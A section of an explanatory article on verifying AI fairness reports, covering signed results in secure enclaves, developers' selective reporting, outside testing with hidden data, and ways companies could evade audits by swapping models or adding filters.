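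### Why a correct figure is not enough

Neither technology shows that a developer has reported every result. The developer of the hiring model could test it in 108 ways on an ordinary computer, choose the best result, and repeat only that test in an enclave, and the signature would still be genuine. An enclave could count the tests run inside it, but not those run on other computers.

Signatures and proofs would stop a developer from claiming a precision of 80% for group B when the real figure was 50%, but they would not force the developer to report precision. The flattering card for the hiring model contains no false figures, so a signature would change nothing on it.

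Signed results could still help indirectly. The economic argument that readers can infer bad results from a developer's silence assumes that developers can hide results but can't lie about them. Signing would make this assumption more realistic. But readers would still need to know whether a silent developer had a result to hide, and they can't learn that from a signature on some other result.

### Outside testing

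An outside tester can choose the groups, metrics and test data, which leaves the developer much less to select. The tester should also use data the developer has not seen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass a certified audit on data its developer already knew and behave differently on fresh data.

Black and colleagues supported an earlier proposal for "discrimination stress-testing" of lenders. A regulator would run a lender's model on a hypothetical population that the lender had not seen, much as regulators test whether banks could survive an imaginary crisis. NIST's face recognition tests already work similarly.

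Hidden test data become less reliable with repeated use. If developers can submit a model, see its score and try again, they can keep whichever version happened to score well. Black and colleagues cite research in which many models were too closely fitted to a test set their developers had never seen. They suggested replacing the hidden data regularly or using several test sets. Limiting the number of attempts would also help, as a US lender does for its developers' bias tests.

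They also wanted companies that sell models for many uses to give customers a simple tool for testing fairness on their own data. Customers whose data lacked the necessary labels could label a small sample by hand. An employer could then measure the hiring model's precision for its own applicants, regardless of what the developer reported on the card. But a small sample gives an imprecise estimate, and the employer might prefer to keep a bad result private. An outside tester therefore needs the right to publish as well as access to the model.

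A company could also cheat by giving the tester a different model from the one it uses. Publishing a hash of the model before the test makes this harder, if people can later check which model made a decision. Laminator makes this check possible by having the enclave sign each decision together with the model's hash.

Signing a single decision adds a large percentage to its computing time because the decision itself is so quick to compute. In the experiments by Duddu and colleagues, signing increased the time per decision by between 40% and almost 4,000%. A faster kind of signature reduced this to between 17% and 117%. (The paper's table gives 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table imply the higher figures.) The delay was still at most about a tenth of a second, which would hardly matter to a job applicant.

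The signature covers only the model, though. After passing the test, an employer could raise the cut-off score or add a filter that rejects people before the model scores them, without changing the model's hash. Vladimirova and colleagues therefore want developers of commercial products to report on the whole system people use, including its filters and refusals.

Testers can avoid much of this problem by using a product as ordinary customers do, without warning the company. This works for a public chatbot or a face recognition service that anyone can buy. It is much harder with a hiring tool, because the tester would have to pose as hundreds of applicants and would see only who got an interview.
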